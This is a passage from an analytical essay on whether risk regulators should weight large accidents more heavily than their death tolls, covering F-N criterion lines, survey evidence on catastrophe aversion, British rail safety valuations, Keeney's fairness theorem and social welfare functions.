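Easwaran extends Buchak's theory by letting the weights become infinite, which brings it closer to a minimax rule. If the function is R(p) = −log(1 − p), the worst outcome has infinite weight, so the gamble with the better worst outcome always ranks higher. The other outcomes still count when the worst ones are equal. Easwaran compares an even chance of 2 or 0 with a gamble that has equal chances of 2, x and 0. For someone risk-neutral, the two are equally good when x is 1. Under this rule they are equally good when x is 0.83, because the second gamble has a lower chance of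 the worst outcome.

Even this rule does not support a criterion line. It ranks systems by the largest accident each could have, however rare, whereas the test against a criterion line depends on the highest ratio of the F-N curve to the limit. Under the rule, the plant that can kill 10 people would rank above the stepped system that can kill 1,000, which is the opposite of the result from the line. The rule would also be useless for regulation, because it would rank a plant that might kill 1,001 people once in a billion years below one that killed 1,000 every year.

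Under both theories, any improvement to a possible outcome must improve the evaluation. The score v does not meet this requirement. Suppose the line is 1/n, and a site has 100-death accidents at a frequency of 0.01 a year and 10-death accidents at 0.05 a year. The 100-death accidents set the score at 1. Preventing all the 10-death accidents would save an average of 50 lives a century but leave the score at 1. Easwaran describes a similar fault in Wald's rule, which he calls classic maximin.

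### What engineers and regulators have done

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international body of engineers, discussed the criticism at a workshop in Trondheim in June 2023. Five groups recorded their conclusions in *Results of the different group discussions*. All five expressed reservations about F-N curves or risk aversion, but they did not all say the same thing:

- One group advised against including risk aversion as a factor, without mentioning F-N curves.
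- Another agreed that F-N curves are an unsuitable way to represent risk aversion. It accepted that a large accident can cost society more than many small ones, and suggested allowing for this through what society is willing to pay for safety.
- A third listed F-N curves among the inconsistencies to avoid. For safety of life, it wanted analysts to concentrate on possible safety measures and how well they work, instead of on meeting a set level of risk.
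- A fourth wanted to avoid F-N criteria altogether, although it thought an upper limit on fatalities might be needed as a backstop.
- The last warned against the misuse of F-N curves.

The slides are workshop notes, not an engineering standard. The groups' agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Høj, who presented the criticism to the workshop, sits on the committee's board. Still, the fourth group's backstop is compatible with the criticism if the limit applies to expected deaths or to a single death toll, because limits of either kind can be added across sites.

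Regulators have changed less, and there is no clear case of one abandoning its criterion line because of Evans and Verlander's argument. Hong Kong and the Netherlands have kept theirs, and Spouge and Skjong cited the criticism in their maritime study but still updated the lines for ships. In Britain, O'Donnell found no significant disadvantages in F-N curves, noted the concern about disutility, citing Hirst, and proposed guidelines based on three comparison lines. The closest to a change is the advice to British inspectors to judge by expected deaths, but HSE justified it instead with research that questioned giving extra weight to large accidents.

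## Whether people want large accidents weighted more heavily

Supporters of a steep line often say that the public wants one, as TU Delft does for the Dutch slope of −2. Psychologists and economists have tested this claim by asking people whether they would rather prevent small accidents or large ones, which is a more direct test than accident records allow. Most respondents did not want large accidents weighted more heavily, although many of the questions were poorly suited to measuring this preference.

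### Saving lives one at a time

Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students to choose between two safety rules. One rule saved more lives, but in accidents that kill one person each, while the other reduced accidents that kill many people at once. Over 70% chose the rule that saved more lives.

A risk-neutral student would make the same choice, so the result does not show that the students cared less about deaths in large accidents. But it does limit how much extra weight they can have given those deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of such studies by the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), puts the large accidents at 300 deaths each and mentions a 10% difference in expected deaths. If the first rule saved 10% more lives, anyone who chose it had an exponent below about 1.02. According to the review, the rule against large accidents would have saved more, which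 would put the exponent below about 0.98. Either way, most of the students rejected even the mild exponent of 1.2, which would count each death in a 300-death accident as about three single deaths.

When Slovic and colleagues described the death toll as uncertain, students' support for the rule against large accidents rose from under 30% to about 43%, though most still preferred to save lives one at a time. The students may have feared that the true toll would be higher than the estimate, or they may have disliked the uncertainty itself. The death toll of a real disaster is never known in advance, so questions with exact numbers may understate how much people worry about large accidents.

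### Accidents as warnings

In a smaller study, Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten accidents. The women's worry and their demand for action depended on what an accident revealed about future danger, not on how many people it killed. An accident in a familiar system may reveal little even if it kills many people, while a minor failure in a new technology can suggest that its designers do not understand it.

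A sample of 21 is too small to show much about the public, but the researchers saw the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, yet it led to stricter regulation and heavy costs for the whole nuclear industry. Raising the death toll to a power would give such an accident no weight, as with the Buncefield fire. Slovic and colleagues concluded that no function of the number of deaths can represent the social impact of an accident.

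If the aim is to measure social impact, their conclusion counts against an exponent of 1 as much as against an exponent of 2. It also applies to Evans and Verlander's expected disutility, which depends only on death tolls. A risk-neutral official who already estimates other costs separately can accept the conclusion more easily than a supporter of a steep line can.

Part of the reaction to a warning is also a reasonable response to evidence. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a new type of plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and allow a 5% chance that the true frequency is once in 100 years. If an accident happens in the first ten years, the probability of the higher frequency rises to about 83%, and the expected frequency of accidents becomes about 14 times higher. This calculation does not depend on the number of deaths. A regulator who takes the warning seriously should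 therefore raise the estimate of the plant's F-N curve, and does not need a steeper criterion line to do so.

### One certain death or a hundred small risks

In an early British study, people preferred the opposite of what the students chose. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, compared two situations with one expected death each. In one, one unidentified member of a group is certain to die. In the other, every member faces a small independent risk. Rheinberger and Treich report that the group had 100 members, that each member's risk in the second situation was 1 in 100, and that 100 of the 118 people questioned approved of sacrificing one person to save the other 99.

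Hammerton and colleagues interpreted the majority's answer as catastrophe aversion, because the independent risks could kill more than one person. That answer is consistent with an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, for example, the independent risks have an expected disutility of 1.99, compared with 1 for the certain death.

But the question did not involve anything that most people would call a catastrophe. Under the independent risks, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of one death and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of more than five deaths is about 1 in 2,000. Someone could prefer the certain death without having a view on whether an explosion that kills 300 people is worse than 300 separate accidents that each kill one person.

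The wording may also explain the difference. The British question offered the certain survival of 99 people in return for one death. The American students compared two ways of reducing accidents, neither of which guaranteed anyone's survival. People often choose a certain rescue over a gamble, even when they would choose the gamble if the same outcomes were described as deaths.

The British result was not stable either. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Fairness may be one reason, because independent risks leave everyone with a chance of survival, while the sacrifice means that somebody is certain to die. Keeney had argued that anyone who wants risk shared more equally should prefer independent risks. Hammerton and colleagues limited their conclusion to the kind of alternatives they had described.

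### Nineteen results

In their review, Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. They define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two distributions with the same expected deaths. Thirteen results point to a risk-prone attitude, which they call catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

The count overstates how consistent the evidence is, because the studies asked very different questions. The best known of them is a choice that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme leads to exactly 400 deaths. The other gives a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. The expected number of deaths is 400 either way. Tversky and Kahneman described the outcomes to some people as deaths and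 to others as lives saved, and in 2001 Druckman added a version that mentioned both:

| Description of the outcomes | Chose the gamble, Tversky and Kahneman | Chose the gamble, Druckman |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 78% | 77% |
| Deaths and lives saved | Not asked | 57% |
| Lives saved only | 28% | 32% |

Choices between the same outcomes can therefore make the public look risk-prone or risk-averse, depending on the wording. Risk analysts count deaths, so the first row is arguably closest to how an F-N curve presents the problem. Fischhoff tested choices in that form in 1983, with death tolls from 100 to 100,000, and at least 70% of people chose the gamble in every case. With the fuller description in the middle row, a much smaller majority chose the gamble.

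Other results in the list provide little evidence about attitudes to accident size. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. They could give everyone the same dose, which left each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, which left northerners with a 5% chance and southerners with a 15% chance. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses. The review counts this as a risk-prone choice, because equal doses spread the possible death tolls slightly more widely. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference far too small to explain why almost everyone chose equal doses. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

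In a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% disagreed. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the 67% thought separate accidents were worse, but people who think the two are equally bad would also disagree.

The same people then said how they would spend a fixed safety budget, and this time they could call the options equally good. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that 23% preferred to prevent large accidents, 46% preferred to prevent small ones and 31% had no preference. This is some of the clearest evidence in the review against giving large accidents extra weight, although fewer than half of the respondents favoured preventing small ones.

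A 2012 Swedish study of traffic safety compared the preferences of the public with those of officials. Members of the public preferred preventing frequent accidents with one death each to preventing rare large ones. About 40% of the officials chose each option, and 20% were indifferent. Regulators who consult only their colleagues could therefore overestimate public support for a steep line.

### Estimates of the exponent

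A few studies measured how strongly people weight accident size, instead of only asking which option they preferred. Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006) and Rheinberger (2010) asked people to adjust one gamble until it seemed as bad as another, then repeated this with new numbers to estimate an exponent for each person. In both studies the exponent was below 1 for most people.

Rheinberger also asked people to choose between combinations of accident frequency and deaths on roads, and estimated an average exponent of 0.84. At that value, an accident with six deaths counts as 4.5 single deaths. The same formula would count a disaster with 1,000 deaths as about 330 single deaths, but the choices in his experiment involved only one to six deaths a year.

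Besides the sacrifice question, two results favour aversion, and both come from unusual settings. In 1991, Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French officials what probability of a 100-death accident would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of a 10-death accident. A risk-neutral person would answer 1 in 100, and someone with an exponent of 2 would answer 1 in 1,000. The officials were strongly averse to the larger accidents. However, Rheinberger and Treich point out that the officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the constraints of their jobs.

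Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to large accidents in 2006 when they asked people what they would pay to reduce the risks of power generation, including nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths. People focused more on how many would die if the accident happened than on its probability. The study involved much larger accidents than Rheinberger's, but also a technology that many people fear, so the result could be due to the number of deaths, the fear of radiation or both.

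### Why people might discount large accidents

Rheinberger and Treich consider several explanations, and suggest that the most important may be a dislike of unequal outcomes. If everyone in a group lives or dies together, nobody is singled out. Friedl and colleagues gave this idea some support in 2014, when they found in experiments with real money that people would pay more to insure against losses that strike individuals independently than against losses that strike everyone at once. But sharing a financial loss is very different from dying together, so the finding may not apply to fatal accidents.

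Another explanation for the low exponents is that people lose their sense of scale as numbers grow, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people were largely insensitive to how many lives a measure would save when many more were at risk. If numbing is the cause, people might reject the low exponents on reflection, whereas they may well endorse exponents that come from a concern for fairness.

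Blame could also be a factor. When asked follow-up questions, Rheinberger's participants said that officials should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but they treated rare large ones as chance events. In practice the reverse often happens, and a single disaster leads to an inquiry and calls for officials to resign.

In experiments with money, people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. This well-known tendency should have pushed the answers the other way, because it would make a rare disaster look worse. The review concludes that the tendency either does not apply to choices about lives or is outweighed by stronger influences.

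People's answers also depend on what they have just seen. In 2009, Olivola and Sagara showed people different patterns of death tolls from past events before asking about the 600-person disease, and the patterns affected their choices. An exponent measured after a month of disaster news might therefore differ from one measured at another time.

### Railtrack's two values

In 1994, British Rail gave large accidents extra weight by adopting two values for preventing a death, as Jones-Lee and Spackman describe. The lower value, £715,330 in 1992 prices, was the government's figure for roads. British Rail applied it where people had substantial control over the risk, as in accidents that kill one person on a platform. It applied the higher value, £2 million, to risks that affected many people, gave them little control or were already high.

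The ratio of 2.8 came from experts' judgements about six factors, so the higher value did not measure how passengers felt about accident size. David Ball of the University of East Anglia directed the study, which asked people with long experience of safety decisions how much each factor should count. The factors were the potential for catastrophe, lack of control, dread, unfamiliarity, blame and whether the benefits went to people other than those at risk.

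Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks and signals, kept the same ratio. *Railway Safety* (Brearley, 2000), a presentation by a member of Railtrack's safety directorate, lists £1.15 million per death for single deaths and £3.22 million per death for multiple deaths or risks close to intolerable. The weight on each death rises once, between one death and two, and then stays the same, so an accident with two deaths counts as 5.6 single deaths and one with 100 deaths counts as 280. No single exponent fits both figures, because it would have to be about 2.5 for two deaths and 1.2 for 100.

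The higher value soon lost official support. In July 2002 a minister told Parliament that HSE no longer encouraged a higher figure for rail than for roads, according to Hansard (2002). He cited both research on what people would pay for safety and expert evidence given to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. Railway Safety, the industry's safety body, was still using £3.46 million for multiple deaths at the time. The transport department valued road and rail deaths at the same £1.14 million when it appraised railway investments, according to another answer in Hansard (2002).

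A much larger survey then tested whether the public supported the premium. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, describe interviews in June 2006 that asked a national sample of 1,033 people how many deaths of one kind a safety measure would have to prevent to be as desirable as preventing a given number of single deaths. On average, people valued preventing a death in a multiple-death crash caused by signal failure 1.28 times as highly as preventing a single death. The average ratio for a fire in a tunnel was 1.12, and the median was 1 in both cases.

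Symmetric disagreement between people could explain why the averages seem to give mild support for extra weight. If two people hold exactly opposite views, one valuing a death in a large accident at twice a single death and the other at half, their average ratio is 1.25. The median avoids this problem. Covey and colleagues recommended no premium for deaths in multiple-death accidents, and the International Railway Safety Council's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) describes a single value of about £1.6 million for the British industry.

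Elsewhere, the rules still gave large accidents some extra weight. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that the railway inspectorate's rule of thumb for gross disproportion used a factor of 1 to 2 where the risk to each person was low and there was no societal risk, but 3 where there was some societal risk.

### Dread, blame and accident size

HSE commissioned research on whether people's fear of particular kinds of death justified placing a higher value on preventing them. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of two surveys and a review. In the first survey, 78 people in small groups compared risks twice, first knowing only the probability of dying from each cause and then also knowing what the causes were. Any change in their answers indicated how much they dreaded the cause itself.

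People dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places. But they were also less concerned about causes that were already rare, and this largely cancelled out the dread. The researchers therefore recommended the road value, then £1.38 million, for all the causes they studied. The survey did not vary how many people died together, so it shows only that dread of train accidents does not by itself justify a higher value.

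The second survey asked people to act as citizens and set priorities for public spending. The victims' age, the length of their suffering and who was to blame mattered most. People gave clear priority to rail passengers over car drivers when the drivers were at fault, but when somebody else was to blame for the car deaths, the estimated ratio fell to 1.16. The apparent concern about train disasters may therefore be largely a judgement about responsibility.

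Michael Spackman, the economist who wrote the review, criticised HSE's exponent of 1.4 for major hazard sites. Hirst and Carter of HSE had chosen it because it seemed to give reasonable results. It multiplied a site's expected deaths by 3.6 if the largest accident would kill 100 people, by 6.9 for 1,000 and by 13.9 for 10,000. They wanted this factor to stay below 10 for most sites. Spackman objected that they had no evidence that the public shared their view, and thought it unlikely that any power of the death toll would describe people's concerns, even for chemical plants alone.

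He also quotes a House of Lords debate from 2003, in which a member recalled asking why deaths counted for more when many people died together. A minister had told him that ministers disliked the publicity. Publicity can affect spending. Spackman puts the cost of a new train protection system at over £10 million per death prevented, about three times Railtrack's higher value, and suggests that the same money might have prevented 100 times as many deaths on the roads. The system's supporters could point to past crashes it would have prevented, which made the decision not to install it easy to blame, whether or not the public gave extra weight to large accidents.

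### What the answers can settle

These studies seriously weaken the claim that a slope of −2 reflects what the public wants. Most people in the surveys of road and rail safety gave large accidents no extra weight. A regulator who defends a steep line by appealing to public aversion needs evidence about the specific hazard. The study of nuclear accidents suggests that such evidence may exist for some technologies.

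This evidence does not justify a line flatter than −1. Fairness or wording could explain many of the risk-prone answers, and most studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The participants were mostly Americans and Europeans answering hypothetical questions in a role that few of them had held. Rheinberger and Treich say it is unclear whether people are catastrophe-averse.

Surveys are also a poor way to estimate the indirect harm from a disaster. Spackman lists public inquiries, legal costs, lost business and the time of government officials, all of which an analyst can measure from past accidents.

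Finally, people's attitudes to accidents do not determine the slope of a line, even if they are stable and well measured. A public with an exponent of exactly 1 might still want a slope steeper than −1 to limit expected deaths when the worst accident is uncertain. The surveys asked people to compare accidents and safety measures, so a regulator would have to ask them separately about this reason for a steep line.

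## Whether large accidents ought to count for more than their death toll

Surveys can show that most people give large accidents no extra weight, but most people could be wrong. The moral question is whether 100 deaths in one explosion are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents and, if so, why. One of the best-known arguments, based on fairness, suggests that the deaths in one explosion are less bad.

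### Keeney's theorem

Suppose a plant can operate in two ways with the same expected deaths. One puts all the risk on a few neighbours, and the other spreads it equally. Many people would prefer the second because it is fairer. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980, in *Equity and Public Risk*, that anyone who expresses this preference through the disutility of a number of deaths must be risk-prone. (Hammerton and colleagues reused his title for the survey described earlier.)

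Two people are enough to show why. Suppose they face independent risks of dying, p and q. Both die with probability pq, and exactly one dies with probability p + q − 2pq. This gives

expected disutility = d(1)(p + q − 2pq) + d(2)pq = d(1)(p + q) + [d(2) − 2d(1)]pq

The first term on the right depends only on expected deaths, p + q. Moving some risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one leaves this sum unchanged but increases the product pq, which is largest when the risks are equal. Equal risks therefore have a lower expected disutility than unequal ones only if the term in square brackets is negative, which means that two deaths together count for less than two separate deaths, or d(2) < 2d(1).

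The table compares risks of 0.2 and 0 with risks of 0.1 each:

| | Risks of 0.2 and 0 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Chance that one person dies | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Chance that both die | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected disutility, exponent 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Exponent 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Exponent 1.2 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.200 | 0.220 |

Keeney concluded that fairness conflicts with aversion to catastrophes. If the theorem were a good guide to criterion lines, it would support a slope flatter than −1.

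However, the conflict is very small at the levels of risk that regulators deal with. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant. If half of them face independent risks of 2 in 1,000 and the rest face none, the expected disutility with an exponent of 2 is 1.998. If everyone faces an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, it is 1.999, so spreading the risk evenly makes almost no difference. If the risk is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single explosion that would kill all 1,000 people, the expected disutility is 1,000, about 500 times as high.

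### Risks with a common cause

Independence is a poor assumption for explosions and floods, which kill many people because they strike many at once. Without that assumption, the conflict can disappear. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, give the example of a country with two cities of 50 people each. A hurricane may destroy either city, with equal probability, and would kill everyone in it. The government can spend its budget on protecting one city completely, or split it and halve the risk to both.

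Either way, the chance that 50 people die is the same, and no other death toll is possible. Splitting the budget gives every resident the same risk instead of putting all of it on one city. Even a government that is very averse to disasters can therefore choose the fairer option, because it doesn't make a disaster more likely.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, worked out when the conflict remains. For two people, the formula for expected disutility still holds if the probability that both die replaces pq. Equalising their risks makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic only if it makes their dying together more likely. In one of their examples, two people start with independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, and a policy changes both risks to 3/8. The result depends on how the new risks are correlated:

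| Risks | Correlation | Chance that both die | Change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 0.125 | Starting point |
| 3/8 each | −0.6 | 0 | Lower |
| 3/8 each | −0.07 | 0.125 | None |
| 3/8 each | 0 | 0.141 | Higher |
| 3/8 each | 1 | 0.375 | Higher |

Keeney's result covers the fourth row. Bernard and colleagues showed that the result holds for two people whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. Their example of a rising correlation is a car navigation system that compensates for differences in driving skill. It makes drivers' risks more equal, but a software fault could cause crashes in many cars on the same day.

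With three or more people, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to determine which option is more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues describe three people with risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and a policy that makes all three risks 1/2. No two people's risks are correlated before or after the change. The chance of exactly two deaths rises from 5/16 to 3/4, but the chance of three deaths falls from 1/8 to zero. The policy raises the expected disutility from 2.875 to 3 if the disutility of n deaths is n², but lowers it from 6.375 to 6 if the disutility is n³. Two catastrophe-averse officials could therefore disagree about whether the fairer option is also the more catastrophic.

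### Fairness in exposure and fairness in outcome

The theorem also assumes that disutility depends only on the number of deaths, so no choice of the function d(n) can fully express a concern for fairness. Suppose one of two people must die, and an official can either toss a coin or always choose the same person. Most people would say the coin toss is fairer, but d(n) gives both options the same disutility because exactly one person dies either way.

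Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, dealt with this by distinguishing two kinds of fairness. Ex ante equity concerns the risks people face beforehand, and ex post equity concerns how the deaths are distributed. Their model takes account of both, along with the loss of life itself. Sarin drew a similar distinction that year.

A simple rule, not taken from their model, shows how this removes the contradiction. Suppose an official uses a disutility of n² and adds a penalty of k(p − q)² when two people face unequal risks p and q. The total disutility is 0.20 + 0.04k for risks of 0.2 and 0, and 0.22 for risks of 0.1 each. If k is above 0.5, the official prefers equal risks while still counting two deaths in one accident as equivalent to four single deaths. The official can then treat fairness and avoiding catastrophes as separate aims and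 weigh one against the other.

An official who values fair chances may prefer a coin toss to either of two equally good choices. This preference violates the independence axiom, as a criterion line does when it passes a coin toss between two failing sites. But the official at least has a reason, since the toss gives both people a chance. Keeney and Winkler stay within expected utility theory by counting a fair process as one of the consequences. The official must then remember how the choice was made, or there would be the same reason to toss the coin again after it landed.

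Concern for fair outcomes can favour the option that risks a larger accident. Gajdos and colleagues imagine four passengers on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two seats, so that exactly two passengers die, or put all four in the lifeboat, which would have a 1/2 chance of sinking and killing them all. Each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying either way. Someone averse to catastrophes would draw lots, while someone who wants the passengers to share the same fate would put them all in the lifeboat.

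This reason for discounting a large accident hardly applies to industrial accidents, because nearly everyone in the country survives them. One way to measure inequality of outcome is to count the pairs in which one person dies and the other survives. If n people die in a population of N, there are n(N − n) such pairs. In the lifeboat, two deaths create four pairs and four deaths create none. In a country of 60 million, one accident with 100 deaths creates fewer pairs than 100 single-death accidents, but only by about two pairs per million. Equality of outcome therefore gives a regulator almost no reason to choose a slope flatter than −1.

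### Who dies together

The number of deaths also leaves out how the victims are connected. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective. If they fly separately, one of them is certain to be on the defective plane, and the others will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1/4 chance that all four die, but almost no chance that one of them loses the others. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

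Any exponent above 1 implies that the family should split up, and any exponent below 1 implies that the President and Vice President should share a plane. But whether either group should travel together depends on who the travellers are and how their deaths would affect others.

Gajdos and colleagues argue that the number of people someone dies with can matter in itself. They suggest that soldiers may find death easier to face with others, which would be a reason to send them on patrol in groups. They also imagine a factory with five workers, where an accident would kill everyone on shift, and compare three rotas. Each worker's risk of death is the same under all three rotas. The probability of each death toll is also the same, at 1/2 for no deaths, 1/4 for one death and 1/4 for three.

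Two rotas can have the same F-N curve and the same individual risks but distribute the chance of dying alone differently. Under one rota, a single worker bears the whole 1/4 chance of dying alone, while under the other, two workers have a 1/8 chance each. If it is worse to die alone, the second rota spreads that burden more fairly. The authors leave open how much such differences should count, and different societies may reasonably disagree.

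How deaths are distributed across groups may matter more for policy. Fishburn and Sarin (1991) developed measures of this distribution in *Dispersive equity and social risk*. An accident that kills 100 people in a village of 200 has the same death toll as one that kills 100 travellers from all over the country, but only the first kills half of a community. If large accidents are given extra weight out of concern for communities, that weight should depend on the share of a community that dies.

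### Theories of social welfare

A more general approach is to start from a theory of what makes society better off and ask whether it gives large accidents extra weight. Economists express such theories as social welfare functions, which rank policies by how they affect everyone's well-being. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, tested three standard ones:

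- A utilitarian function adds up everyone's expected well-being.
- An ex ante prioritarian function gives more weight to people with worse prospects. It applies a concave function, such as a square root, to each person's expected well-being and then adds up the results.
- An ex post prioritarian function gives more weight to people who actually end up worse off. It applies the concave function to each person's well-being in every possible outcome, adds up the results and averages over the outcomes.

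None of the three standard functions is catastrophe-averse, and neither is standard cost-benefit analysis. All four add up separate values for each person, so the value of one person's survival does not depend on how many others die. The three functions differ on fairness, because when wealth is equal, only the ex ante prioritarian function ranks equal risks above unequal ones.

Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the differences with two people and a coin toss. In one case, both people live or both die. In another, the coin decides which of them dies. In the last, the same person dies however the coin lands. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, and the concave function is a square root, the welfare values are:

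| Function | Both live or both die | Coin decides who dies | Same person always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of total well-being, averaged | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of total well-being, averaged | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two functions transform society's total well-being in each outcome before averaging. Adler and colleagues proved that, when everyone has the same wealth, this makes a utilitarian or ex post prioritarian function catastrophe-averse if and only if the transformation is strictly concave, like the square root. A convex transformation, like the square, makes the function rank risks higher when people are more likely to live or die together. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has proposed a convex transformation for prioritarian functions, based on equality of outcome.

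No function that Adler and colleagues examined is both catastrophe-averse and in favour of equal risks, but they did not examine mixtures of functions. Averaging the second and fourth rows gives 1.06, 1.21 and 1, so the mixture ranks the coin that decides who dies above both the shared disaster and always choosing the same victim. As with the penalty for unequal risks, an official can value both avoiding catastrophes and equalising risks by deciding how much each one counts.

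### The price of giving extra weight to the deaths themselves

A rescue example shows why the standard functions treat each person separately. Suppose 100 miners are trapped and rescuers can reach only one of them. With a disutility of n², saving that miner reduces the disutility by 199, from 10,000 to 9,801. Saving a miner trapped alone elsewhere reduces it by only 1. Each rescue saves one life, and the other 99 miners die in either case, so it is hard to see why their deaths should make one rescue 199 times as valuable as the other. Even with an exponent of 1.2, it would be about three times as valuable.

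Giving large accidents extra weight can also lead an official to choose an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose the official must decide which of two hazards 100 people will face. The first is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that kills them all. The second gives each person an independent 1.1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The explosion hazard is safer for each person and has fewer expected deaths, 0.10 compared with 0.11. But if disutility is the number of deaths raised to the power 1.2, the explosion hazard has an expected disutility of 0.25, against 0.11 for the independent risks. An official who minimises expected disutility would therefore choose the independent risks, which raise everyone's chance of dying by a tenth.

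This violates the Pareto principle, which requires an official to choose an option that everyone prefers. Rheinberger and Treich note that welfare functions based on outcomes can all conflict with this principle, though some economists defend such conflicts. A supporter of extra weight can reply that the example assumes people care only about their own survival, when they may also want some of their family, friends and town to survive. If so, they might prefer the independent risks, and the official would not be overruling them. But the extra weight would then come from what happens to other people and to the town, not from the number of deaths.

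### Harm beyond the deaths

Keeney (1980), in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, divided the effects of fatal accidents into a direct personal impact and an indirect impact on society, modelled preferences for each separately and combined the two models. An official using this approach can count every death equally in the personal part and still treat a disaster as worse than its death toll alone implies, because the societal part may grow faster than the number of deaths.

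The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an extreme example of this idea, which Rheinberger and Treich quote. One problem is certain to kill 200 people. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population. Both have 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would address the second problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200. This is plausible even if every death counts equally, since the survivors would have lost most of the people who grow their food, treat their illnesses and keep order.

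Smaller disasters cause indirect harm too, but much of it depends on something other than the number of deaths:

- Overwhelmed emergency services cause further deaths, among the injured and among people elsewhere who need an ambulance that night. An analyst should add these deaths to the death toll. If the death toll already includes them, an exponent meant to cover the same problem counts them twice.
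- A destroyed community leaves survivors without neighbours, schools or jobs. This harm depends on the share of the community that dies, and on how many homes and workplaces are lost.
- The loss of an institution depends on who dies. An accident that kills a hospital's only surgical team may do more lasting harm than one that kills ten times as many people with different jobs.

Some indirect harm occurs even if the accident never happens. *Resource allocation, equity and public risk* compares a disaster that would kill many people at once with hazards that kill a few each year, with the same expected deaths over a planning period. In its model, a person's choice between the two depends partly on how anxious each would make them, the length of the period, and how much they value later years relative to earlier ones. People near a dangerous dam may worry for decades about a flood that never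 comes, and a formula based on death tolls leaves out this worry.

### Estimating the harm or using an exponent

An official can allow for indirect harm in two ways. One is to estimate this harm for each type of accident as a number of single deaths, H, and add it to the death toll, n, for a total of n + H. The other is to raise the death toll to a power, b, and use n^b.

The two methods agree on every choice if H equals n^b − n for every accident. With an exponent of 1.2, for example, an accident that kills 100 people would have to cause other harm equal to about 151 single deaths. If H is proportional to the number of deaths, the direct estimate gives the same ranking as an exponent of 1. Even when neither condition holds, the two methods will often rank a pair of options the same way if one is much worse.

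They can disagree when accidents with the same death toll do different amounts of other harm. Suppose an airliner crash would kill 100 travellers from across the country, and an explosion would kill 100 people in a village of 200. The crash is three times as likely, but the explosion does 20 times as much other harm:

| Accident | Yearly frequency | Deaths | Other harm, in single deaths | Yearly harm, direct estimate | Yearly harm, exponent 1.2 |
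|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | 3 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Village explosion | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Preventing the explosion does more good according to the direct estimate, but when the exponent is used, preventing the crash seems to do three times as much good as preventing the explosion. No other exponent would reverse this second ranking, because both accidents have the same death toll.

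The methods also differ when a measure reduces the other harm without saving lives. Suppose the government could guarantee the village temporary housing, replacement doctors and a new school after an explosion, and this would cut the other harm from 400 to 200. The guarantee is worth 0.2 single deaths a year under the direct estimate, but it is worth nothing under the exponent, because the same 100 people would die. If people worry about disasters because of the harm to survivors, the exponent is a poor way to express that worry.

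Supporters of an exponent can answer that indirect harm is hard to measure, so officials who try to estimate it may leave much of it out, whereas even a rough exponent gives it some weight. The risk of omission is real, but choosing an exponent does not make the size of the harm any more certain. If analysts think the indirect harm from a 100-death accident is equivalent to between 20 and 400 single deaths, the corresponding exponent is between 1.04 and 1.35, well below 2.

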